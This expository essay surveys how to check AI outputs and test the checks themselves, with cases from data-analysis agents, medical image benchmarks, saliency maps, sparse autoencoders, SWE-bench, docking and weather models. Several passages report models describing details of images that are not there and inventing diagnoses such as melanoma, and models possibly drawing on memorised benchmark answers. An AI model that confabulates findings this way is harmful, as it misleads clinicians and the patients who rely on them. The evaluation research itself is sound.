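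Human analysts also disagree about such questions. In an earlier project, 29 teams analysed the red-card data. Three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the same scale, and 76% came out as a "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The teams' scores were also more spread out. Some of the variation therefore comes from the questions, and an expert would see it with any analyst.

### What passing both checks leaves open

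The footballers' data pass both checks easily. On the shuffled version, the scores averaged 23.2 with a standard deviation of 5.4, so by Cantelli's inequality at most 4% of them can have been above 50. A "yes" was therefore more than 20 times as likely on the real data as on the shuffled data. This is strong evidence that the dataset contains an association the agent can find, but much weaker evidence that referees treat players differently because of their skin colour.

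Shuffling removes every association in the data, including any produced by a third factor. Suppose darker-skinned players more often play in defence, and defenders get more red cards. An agent that forgot to adjust for position would answer "yes" on the real data and "no" on the shuffled data, passing both checks even though its explanation was wrong. Shuffling also can't reveal bias in how the data were collected. If a bank discouraged some women from applying for a mortgage, they would be missing from both the original and the shuffled files of applications.

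A badly posed question can also lead an agent to answer "yes" on shuffled data. The chimpanzee question covers age, sex and help together but does not specify what the answer should be if only one has an effect. In one run on shuffled data, the agent found an effect of sex but none of age or help, and called this a weak "yes". With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

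The checks also do not fully rule out that the agent is recalling published answers. The datasets come from published papers and textbooks, and Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have seen them in training. An agent that only repeated the published answer would repeat it on shuffled data too, and the Overlap check would catch it. But an agent could use its memory of the published answer to choose, among several defensible analyses, the one that reproduces it. That analysis would usually find nothing on shuffled data, so the agent would pass.

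Shuffling every column may also make the control too easy. It destroys the relationships among the explanatory variables as well as their link with the outcome, so the affairs data might include a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years. An agent that noticed such oddities could answer "no" without analysing the data well. Shuffling only the outcome column would keep the relationships among the explanatory variables and give a harder test.

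An expert may also need more than a detectable association. For example, a school considering whether to hire more teachers wants to know whether smaller classes help enough to justify the cost. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore tried a control in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1% of the variance in the outcome. The red-card and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks, because the agent's average score on these control data was already above 50. In large datasets, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, and the agent tended to treat significance as a reason to answer "yes".

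An agent can fail both checks without being at fault. If there is no effect, a sound agent should answer "no" on both the real and the shuffled data, which produces a low average and a large overlap. The claim about hurricane names, for example, drew several published rebuttals, so the agent may well have been right to reject it. Because a correct "no" fails the Yes check, the check only tests whether a "yes" has support and is not strictly a sanity check on the agent. An agent that answers "no" to everything would also fail both checks. To tell it apart from a sound agent, the expert needs data with a known effect, like the artificial outcomes in the simulations.

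### Removing the image from medical questions

A similar control for medical AI removes the image from a question about an image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without images.

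| Model | NEJM, with → without | JAMA, with → without | Image required, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 → 37.3 | 69.9 → 68.9 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

Many of the *JAMA* questions describe the patient's history and symptoms in enough detail for a good doctor to answer without the picture, so the small drops on these questions do not show that anything is wrong with the models. However, the small drops do mean that a high score on the *JAMA* set is poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

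On the 175 questions that required the image, GPT-5 got 37.7% right without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to exactly 20%. The original options must have helped the model, perhaps because the questions were in its training data or because some diagnoses are more common than others.

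GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer without the image. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but it led to the worst score in the table. An expert who runs this test should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers. The instructions also matter because Gu and colleagues told the models to reply only with one of the options, which discourages a model from pointing out that the image is missing.

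*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that without such instructions, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 still described details of missing images in more than 60% of cases on average. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. A tester who announces that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without it. Leaving the image out without comment also reproduces a failed upload. In these conditions, Gemini 3 Pro often invented a diagnosis, and serious conditions such as melanoma and heart attacks were among the most common.

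Two models with similar accuracy can depend on the image to very different degrees. In *PathoJev* (2026), a smaller and a larger version of a pathology model scored 94.6% and 95.1% on the same benchmark. Without the images, the smaller version fell to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%. The larger version made better use of clues in the text, a difference that the scores with images did not show.

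Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions kept out of its training, it beat every leading image model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Outscoring radiologists on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

### Swapping the image instead

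A drop in accuracy when the image is removed is hard to interpret because it depends on what the model answers by default. According to *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), medical models that get no image almost always choose "no pathology seen". As a result, they score very well on healthy patients and very badly on sick ones, so the size of the drop depends on the share of sick patients in the test. Lotfinia and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced X-rays with a photograph of a cat. The three language models that do use X-rays answered "No" whenever they answered, and their accuracy was the share of questions for which "No" was correct.

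Replacing the image with a different medical image avoids this problem. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 questions, choosing new images that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign of brittle shortcuts, but note that the new images may have been harder.

The same figures also prove that the model used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have given the same answers both times. Since the right answers differed, its two accuracies could not then have added up to more than 100%. They add up to 135%, so the image must have changed its answer on at least 35% of the questions. For GPT-4o, the sum was 78.3%, which is possible whether or not it used the images.

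### What a clinician can infer

If a model gives the same answers whatever image it receives, a clinician has no reason to use it for reading images, however high its benchmark score. A model that does use the image is harder to judge. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, such models still kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label, which made those answers wrong. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems tested scored between 50% and 73%. A model can therefore pass a test of image use and still read images worse than the person it is meant to help.

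If a system's answer stays the same when somebody covers the part of the X-ray that shows the abnormality, that is only weak evidence that the system ignored the abnormality. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out a region that a radiologist had marked, and the systems that used images changed between 6% and 34% of their correct answers. When the two radiologists read a similar set of covered X-rays, one changed 38% of their correct answers and the other only 13%. Signs of a disease often extend beyond the marked region, and the marks are not always accurate.

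The models' stated probabilities do not help identify the answers that depend on the marked region. On average, every image-using system was less confident in the correct answers that changed when the region was covered than in the correct answers that stayed the same.

A clinician can also run a control on a single case. If a system reports pneumonia, she can ask it the same question about an X-ray she knows is normal. If it reports pneumonia again, she should give its first answer little weight. If its answer changes, something in her patient's X-ray probably made the difference, but it may not have been signs of pneumonia. Very ill patients often have tubes and monitoring wires on their chests, and they may be X-rayed on the ward with a portable machine, which produces different images from the one in the X-ray department. A system that had learned to associate these features with pneumonia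 would pass her control.

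## How to test the check itself

A flawed system can pass the clinician's control with the normal X-ray, so that control, like every other check, has its own error rate. To measure it, an expert can have people label a sample of the system's outputs and see which of the wrong ones the check flagged, or she can plant errors and count how many the check catches.

### A labelled sample

Suppose experts label 200 outputs and compare their labels with the results of a check:

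| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Pass | 16 | 152 | 168 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The chance of error is 20% before the check, 9.5% after a pass (16 of 168) and 75% after a fail (24 of 32). If the expert can tolerate a 10% risk, she may be tempted to accept every output that passes.

However, the check missed 40% of the errors in a sample that contained only 40 of them, so the 95% interval for the share missed runs from about 26% to 55%. Let $m$ be that share. If the system is wrong 20% of the time and 95% of its right outputs pass, then

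$$P(W \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2\,m}{0.2\,m + 0.8 \times 0.95}.$$

The risk after a pass is about 6% at the lower end of the interval and 13% at the upper end, so it could lie on either side of her limit. With 800 labels and the same proportions, the range would still be about 8% to 11%. Both ranges treat the 20% and the 95% as exact, although those two figures are also estimates.

If an expert only needs to know how often outputs that pass are wrong, she can label just those outputs. If she labels only the outputs that failed, she learns how many of the failures are false alarms but nothing about the errors the check missed. The hand audit by Cho and colleagues covered only violations, so it could not measure missed errors.

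Mistakes in the labels also distort the result. Suppose the labellers get 5% of the 200 outputs wrong, regardless of the check's result. They will mark about eight correct outputs as wrong, and nearly all of these will look like missed errors because they pass the check. The measured share of missed errors rises from 40% to about 50%. If the labellers tend to make the same mistakes as the check, the check looks better than it is instead.

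An expert can also use human labels to check whether the test inputs are valid. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) identified the words that most influenced a text classifier and had a language model alter the text, for example by weakening those words or adding misleading ones. An automatic filter kept a new version only if it still read naturally and it and the original implied each other. People then judged the versions, and Chen and Besenk report that a high share of those the filter had accepted were valid.

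The human judgments matter because the filter's scores can be misleading. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The pair scores 0.65 out of 1 for mutual implication, even though a classifier would arguably be right to label the first sentence positive and the second negative.

### Planted errors

If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a random sample of 200 outputs will contain about two errors, which is too few to measure how often a check misses one. A tester can instead take outputs she knows are right, insert mistakes and run the check on them. She then has as many errors as she wants and knows where each one is.

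Errors planted to test a check may be easier to catch than natural ones. The tester can only plant mistakes she has thought of, and if she also designed the check, she probably designed it to catch them. Editing a text to add an error can also leave traces, such as a sentence that contradicts the next one.

Planted errors are also a poor test of consistency checks, because the system did not make them itself. Suppose the system correctly answers that a lawyer studied in La Plata, and the tester changes this to Buenos Aires. When she asks again, the system answers La Plata, and the check flags the mismatch. If the system consistently made this error itself, it would answer Buenos Aires both times and pass. A repetition check could therefore catch every planted error and miss every error that the system repeats.

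The resulting mistake can be large. Suppose the check in the 200-output example catches 95 of 100 planted errors but only 60% of natural ones. An expert who used the planted rate would estimate the risk after a pass at 1.3%, when it is actually 9.5%.

The same mistake affects an estimate of how many errors remain. If a check catches $s$ of $S$ planted errors and $n$ natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to catch, the total number of natural errors is about

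$$N \approx \frac{nS}{s}.$$

In the example, the check catches 95 of 100 planted errors and 24 natural ones. If it caught both kinds at the same rate, there would be about 25 natural errors in total and only one left, but 16 are left.

A tester can make planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes the system has made. She can also compare the check's catch rate for planted errors with its catch rate for a small labelled sample of natural ones. In the example, the check caught 24 of 40 natural errors, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. Even this small sample would show that the 95% catch rate for planted errors does not apply to natural ones.

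### A checker for chest X-ray reports

A radiologist's report can omit something visible in the X-ray without contradicting itself, so a program that reads only the text cannot find the omission. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) introduces RAD-LINTER, a checker that also uses the image. An image classifier scores the X-ray for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs (effusion). A small language model then reads the report and the scores and flags any disagreement. For example, it should flag a report that says "no effusion" when the effusion score is high.

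The researchers first tested this approach by inserting errors into the text of reports. A model that saw only the report achieved an F1 score of 90.5 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found. The inserted errors evidently left clues in the text, so a high score could not show that a checker had compared the report with the image evidence.

In the main test, they left the reports unchanged and varied the scores instead. They paired two real reports with two real sets of scores from other patients, as in this example about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung:

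| | High atelectasis score | Low atelectasis score |
|---|---|---|
| Report says "no atelectasis" | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Report says "atelectasis is present" | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The scores for the other eight findings agreed with both reports. Each report and each set of scores therefore appears once in a consistent pair and once in an inconsistent one. A checker that sees only the report must give the same answer for both pairs that contain it, so it gets exactly one right. The same is true of a checker that sees only the scores. As controls, the researchers ran three systems with only one of the inputs. All three scored exactly 50%, which confirms that the test was built correctly but gives no other information about those systems.

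RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of the 262 inconsistent pairs and 0.6% of the 262 consistent ones, averaged over three training runs. A keyword program and the same language model without special training each flagged 85.5% of the inconsistent pairs, so a test using only those pairs would have rated the two equally. But the keyword program flagged 24% of the consistent pairs, while the model without special training flagged 80%. A flag from the keyword program therefore multiplies the odds of an inconsistency by about 3.5, and a flag from the model multiplies them by less than 1.1.

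The design still allowed a shortcut that uses both inputs. If a report mentions no abnormality but some score is high, the pair is probably inconsistent, whichever finding the score is for. Cheng and colleagues trained a simple program on broad clues like this. It got 94% of pairs right in the groups where the shortcut worked, but only 56.3% in groups where the report without the tested finding mentioned another one. RAD-LINTER got 98.3% right in the latter groups, so this shortcut does not explain its success.

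These results show that RAD-LINTER can compare a report with a set of scores. They don't measure how many naturally occurring errors it would catch, because the scores may be wrong. A sign of disease that a radiologist overlooks is often faint, and the classifier may overlook it too. If the classifier gave a high score to only 60% of overlooked findings, a checker that noticed 97.7% of disagreements would catch about 59% of those findings. The test also used only clearly high or low scores for the finding being checked, and real X-rays will often produce scores in between.

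The reports in the main test were also easier to interpret than usual. The researchers used only reports that two automatic programs had labelled the same way, which excluded nearly half of the reports that mentioned a finding as present or possible. RAD-LINTER's accuracy was 98.5% on this test and 93.4% on a second test without the filter. Clinicians did not check the labels in either test. The researchers also changed the training method after seeing the first version do poorly on both tests, so the final figures may be somewhat optimistic.

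Half of the pairs in the test were inconsistent, but inconsistencies would presumably be much rarer in a hospital. If 5% of reports disagreed with the scores and RAD-LINTER performed as it did in the main test, about 90% of its flags would be correct. If it were right on only 93.4% of both consistent and inconsistent pairs, about 43% of its flags would be correct. Even a correct flag would show only that the report and the scores disagree.

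Cheng and colleagues propose that the next study should use images with their own reports and have radiologists judge a sample of the flags. This would show how many flags point to real errors. To find out how many errors the checker misses, the radiologists would also have to review reports it did not flag.

### The dispute over saliency maps

Experts can measure a check's error rate only if they can tell which outputs are wrong, and for some outputs, such as saliency maps, they usually can't. A saliency map is a picture meant to show which pixels mattered most to a neural network's decision. It might highlight a bird's beak when the network identifies the species. Researchers usually have no independent way to know what the correct map looks like, so they disagree about what a test of these maps proves.

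In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a negative control. They made a saliency map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output to the input. They made new maps and measured how similar these were to the original. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a map that reflects what it learned should change.

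In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares saliency maps from a properly trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The paper argues that if a map stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The plain gradient measures how much the network's score changes when a pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM works from a late layer of the network. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They still looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in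 brightness without using a neural network.

For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several of the network's layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of scaled versions of the picture. But the pixels' signs, which show whether they counted for or against the network's answer, changed almost at once. The method therefore seemed to fail when the comparison ignored the signs and to pass when it included them.

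Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the check are unsuitable for finding faults in a network, but they described their paper as a stepping stone rather than a verdict on existing methods.

### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that a good method can fail a sanity check because of the task. Each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit, so the two maps can be similar even if the method works.

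They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks. Let $S(x; M_t)$ be the map for picture $x$ and a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ the map for a random network. The effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr)\,P(t \mid x),$$

where $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the picture. For Guided Backprop and an ordinary digit, the difference is close to zero if the task is to name the digit. It is large if the task is to say whether someone has deleted the bottom half, because the correct map then looks different.

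Another experiment used pairs of photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and a network trained to name only the object from one group of classes. A correct map highlights the espresso and ignores the baboon. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both did this for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. The paper shows this with example maps that readers judge by eye, which is less of a weakness than usual because the correct answer is known.

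These experiments show that Guided Backprop responds to what a network has learned, but not that it is useful for finding faults on ordinary photographs. If a developer gets almost the same map from a trained network as from a random one, she cannot use the map to tell whether training worked, even if it is correct in both cases.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise the opposite problem, which is that a useless method can pass. One common measure of similarity, SSIM, compares small patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps. It takes a number that shows how close their averages are and multiplies it by

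$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and the result is close to zero. The test then counts the maps as completely different, which is the best possible score. Gradients in many networks are noisy, so their good scores may partly reflect noise.

Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the parts of a picture that each map marked as most important and measuring how much the network's score fell. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation test. They acknowledge that blurring is an imperfect test too, because it produces pictures unlike those the network was trained on.

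Part of their explanation is that a correct map should often stay partly the same. If the lower layers of a network ignore the grass in a picture, the grass cannot affect the output, whatever happens in the layers above. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. A theorem in the paper implies that when random weights combine two equally large groups of signals, one at least five times as strong as the other, the chance that the weaker group outdoes a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 6%.

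This is a good objection to comparing methods after randomising only the upper layers. But it can't explain why Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation, that even a random network may respond to the main object in the picture, fits that result better.

Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a network's weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to decide whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass.

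### A repaired test and its limits

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. To reduce noise, they averaged the maps from 50 slightly altered copies of each picture before the comparison. They also randomised the network from the input upwards, so that no trained layers would remain below the randomised ones.

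After this averaging, the gradient methods did worse and Guided Backprop's results barely changed, as Binder and colleagues would expect. But the largest difference in similarity between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that averaging removed therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap, and most of the difference that Adebayo and colleagues found still needs another explanation.

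The other repair does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how evenly the importance values in each map are spread over a set of ranges, using the entropy $\xi$, and calculates the relative increase after every layer has been randomised:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the new one. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A method that produced only noise would have about the same entropy both times and score about zero, so noise would no longer earn the best score.

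But this measure ignores where the important pixels are. A method could move all the importance from the bird to the sky and still score zero, as long as the values stayed the same. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset, so the repaired test doesn't show which one an expert should use.

This research supports a narrower use of the randomisation test than a simple pass or fail suggests. A map that does not change on a task where the correct map must change is strong evidence against the method. If the map does change, the expert should also run the method twice on the same network, because a map of random numbers would also change. Even if the change comes from the weights, the map may highlight the wrong pixels.

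Researchers still use the test, and some conclude more from it than others. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports that its maps lost their structure as soon as one layer was randomised, and concludes that the method depends on what the network learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further and takes low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because a map can depend on the network and still be wrong about which regions mattered.

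### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A similar question has come up about sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study the inside of language models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each list by combining a few "features", each a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers hope that the features correspond to meaningful concepts, such as a language or a topic, but they usually have no list of the concepts a model uses.

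One control is to randomise the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as features from trained models. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the language model learned. As with the handwritten digits, some of the structure may come from the input, since even a random model responds differently to different words.

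*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead randomises part of the autoencoder. In one version, the feature directions start out random and never change. In another, called "soft-frozen", they can move only slightly. The researchers replaced a language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Autoencoders with fixed directions did somewhat worse than ordinary ones, but soft-frozen ones did about as well and sometimes better.

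Another test measured how well five features could identify a known property of a text. The gap between ordinary autoencoders and the frozen versions was only 3–8%. If nearly random directions score almost as well as trained ones, the score is weak evidence that training found meaningful directions.

Even so, training may find something useful. The rest of the autoencoder still learns in the frozen versions, and the small gaps may reflect real features that these measures detect poorly. But anyone who cites such scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's real concepts needs to show that the autoencoder clearly beats the random versions.

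### Correct code that failed its tests

A check can also mislead experts by rejecting correct outputs. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems in which a model has to fix faulty software, and automatic tests decide whether it succeeded. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The tests rejected some correct solutions for at least 82 of them (59.4%), according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

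Some of the failures that people had read as evidence about the models' programming ability were correct solutions that flawed tests rejected. If the tests for the 82 problems rejected every correct solution, even a perfect programmer would score only 83.6%. The real limit is higher because these tests accept some correct solutions.

A pass on these tests is also harder to interpret. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. If a test accepts only solutions that closely resemble the original programmer's, a model that has memorized the original has an advantage over one that works out an equally good fix. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

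The 59.4% should not be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, where faulty tests were most likely to turn up. Tests for problems that models usually pass may have the opposite fault of accepting wrong solutions, which an audit of failures would not find.

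## Whether the checked property matters for the use

Even a sound test can mislead an expert if her decision doesn't depend on what it measures. A weather model can break a law of physics without affecting tomorrow's forecast. A program that predicts how drugs attach to proteins can pass every test of physical laws and still predict the wrong position for the drug.

Every usable output must have certain properties. If two atoms in a predicted molecule occupy the same space, a chemist who needs exact positions should reject the prediction. Other properties are signs of how a system reaches its answers. A system that gives a right answer for a poor reason may give wrong answers where that reason no longer holds. Some properties have no bearing on the use. For example, the chess engine's inconsistency doesn't matter to a user who only wants a good move.

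The odds formula still applies, but "right" has to mean "good enough for this use". The same check on the same output can therefore have different likelihood ratios for two people who use that output for different purposes.

### Possible poses and correct poses

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Chemists call the attaching molecule a ligand, and its position and shape in the protein a pose. Docking programs predict the pose, and researchers usually score them by the distance between predicted and true atom positions. For $n$ atoms with predicted positions $x_i$ and true positions $y_i$, the score is

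$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|^2}.$$

By convention, a prediction succeeds if the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between the predicted and actual positions of its atoms is at most 2 ångströms (Å), a little more than the length of a typical bond between carbon atoms. But RMSD is an average over all the atoms. If 24 atoms are off by 1 Å and a 25th is off by 5 Å, the RMSD is only 1.4 Å, so the prediction passes even if the 25th atom is inside the protein.

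Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, introduced automated checks for such faults. They test whether the program has returned the molecule it was given, whether bond lengths and angles are plausible, whether rings that should be flat are flat, and whether the ligand overlaps the protein. None of the checks requires the true pose. The tolerances are generous because experimental structures are imperfect too. An earlier study found clashes in 81 of 305 high-quality experimental structures. With these tolerances, nearly all the experimental structures in the two test sets pass.

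The checks changed the ranking of the programs. On 85 well-known complexes (proteins with their ligands), the results were:

| Program | Type | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and physically possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | Deep learning | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | Classical | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | Deep learning | 59% | 6% |
| AutoDock Vina | Classical | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | Deep learning | 45% | 12% |

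DiffDock fell from first place to third. The classical programs' results barely declined, because their search already penalises clashes and keeps bond lengths fixed, whereas the deep-learning programs had to learn these constraints from examples.

A physically possible pose can still be wrong, because a ligand with perfect bond lengths and no clashes may face the wrong way in its pocket or sit in a different pocket. Buttenschoen and colleagues also tested the programs on 308 newer complexes that none of the deep-learning programs had trained on. DiffDock still produced more physically possible poses than the other deep-learning programs, but only 12% of its predictions were both possible and within 2 Å of the experimental pose, compared with 58% for Vina and 55% for Gold.

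How much a fail matters depends on what the chemist wants to know. TankBind placed the ligand within 2 Å in 50 of the 85 well-known complexes, but only five of those poses passed every check. Rejecting the other 45 would discard useful answers if she only wants to know which pocket the drug uses, but she can't use them as they stand if she wants to improve the drug by studying its contacts with the protein. TankBind also often got the molecule's three-dimensional arrangement wrong, so strictly speaking it predicted the pose of a different compound.

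An expert can repair some failures. After a physics program shifted the ligand's atoms to a lower-energy position, the error of one Uni-Mol pose fell from 2.0 Å to 1.1 Å, and the pose passed every check. The repair made many more of the deep-learning poses physically possible, but DiffDock still performed worse than the classical programs.

That ranking is now out of date. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, got about 81% of poses within 2 Å on a later version of the same benchmark, compared with 38% for DiffDock. Given the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 scored over 93% and Vina about 60%. These figures measure only closeness, so they can't be compared directly with the last column of the table.

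### Pockets that should no longer hold the drug

AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, which predicts the shape of a protein and the pose of its ligand together. Masters and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, place a ligand where physical forces would hold it. They used the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, a negatively charged molecule, partly through positively charged amino acids in its binding pocket.

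In three separate tests, the researchers replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so removes most of the contacts; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket; and with amino acids very different in size and polarity from the originals. In all three, the models tended to leave ATP in or near its original place. With glycine, all four models kept the original pose. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 left ATP entirely inside a pocket that should have had no room for it, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms.

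This check assumes that the altered pocket would lose its ligand. Masters and colleagues tested that assumption with physics-based simulations. In the original protein, ATP was bound with a probability of 61%. With phenylalanine or the dissimilar amino acids, the probability fell to zero, but with glycine it was still 42%. The glycine version is therefore a poor test, since a model that leaves ATP in place there may be right.

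A second experiment shows why it is worth simulating the expected result. The researchers added methyl groups one at a time to a glucose molecule, which should gradually stop it from binding to its protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, and the researchers counted this as the expected response. But in the simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and this fell to 6% only with the second. The three models whose predictions hardly changed after the first methyl group agreed better with the simulation than Chai-1 did.

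The researchers also replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. The simulations never reproduced the original pose. All four models still put the molecule with one positive charge in much the same place as before, and even with three charges, none moved it completely out of the pocket. These predictions had no obvious clashes or distorted bonds, so they would probably have passed a check for physical possibility, although the ligand should not have been there.

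To see how common the problem was, Masters and colleagues altered the pockets of 285 complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. Among the predictions with high confidence scores, 78% were within 2 Å of the true pose before the changes. After the changes, 42% to 52% still had the ligand in that position, depending on the alteration. The changes therefore had some effect, but the ligand stayed in place in more than half of the cases the model had originally got right. A co-folding model always returns some pose, so leaving the ligand in the pocket doesn't quite amount to predicting that it binds. Confidence scores gave no warning of the problem, because the share of unchanged poses was much the same at every level of confidence.

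Masters and colleagues suggest that the failure arises because most of these models look up related proteins before making a prediction. When only 11 amino acids out of several hundred are changed, the search will probably find the same relatives, so much of the model's input stays the same. This may not be the whole explanation, because *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a similar failure in predictions of protein shape, including those of ESMFold, which does not look up relatives.

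For many uses, relying on related proteins is reasonable, because they often bind similar molecules in the same place. A chemist who wants a first guess for a natural protein with well-studied relatives can therefore give the benchmark scores more weight than the altered-pocket results. The altered-pocket results matter more if she wants to know whether a mutation in the pocket will make a tumour resistant to a drug, because the models failed at a version of that question. The experiments changed many amino acids at once, and resistance may take only one change, but a model that fails to account for 11 changes is unlikely to be reliable about a single one.

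The evidence on new proteins is less clear. Masters and colleagues repeated the test with MEK1 and an inhibitor, a complex that was not in any of the four models' training data. Three of the models still predicted the original pose well, but they kept almost the same pose in all three altered pockets. However, MEK1 has many known relatives because it belongs to the same large protein family as CDK2. A model that depends on such relatives has less information to use when a protein has no close ones. The researchers warn that accuracy may drop substantially in such cases, though their experiments did not measure by how much.

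### Weather models that forecast well and break physical rules

Most AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion, as conventional models do. In 2023, Huawei's Pangu-Weather was among the first to match or slightly beat the leading conventional model on standard scores, and researchers began to test whether it had learned any physics.

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) started the Pangu model from an average, steady atmosphere and added local disturbances. The disturbances spread outwards at realistic speeds, although the researchers had expected the effects to appear all over the globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented that. In one experiment, they inserted an area of low pressure without any matching wind. On a rotating planet, air first rushes towards the low and then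 turns until it flows around it. In Pangu's forecast, the wind was blowing inwards at about 5 metres per second after one hour and nearly around the low after six. In another experiment, a weak low over the Atlantic did not grow, but one deeper than about 5 hectopascals (the unit of air pressure) became a hurricane. When the researchers removed all moisture, even a strong low decayed.

These results are impressive for conditions unlike the training data. But Hakim and Masanam judged them against textbook knowledge and did not run a conventional model for comparison, so the results show that the system produced the right kind of response, but not whether the response was the right size.

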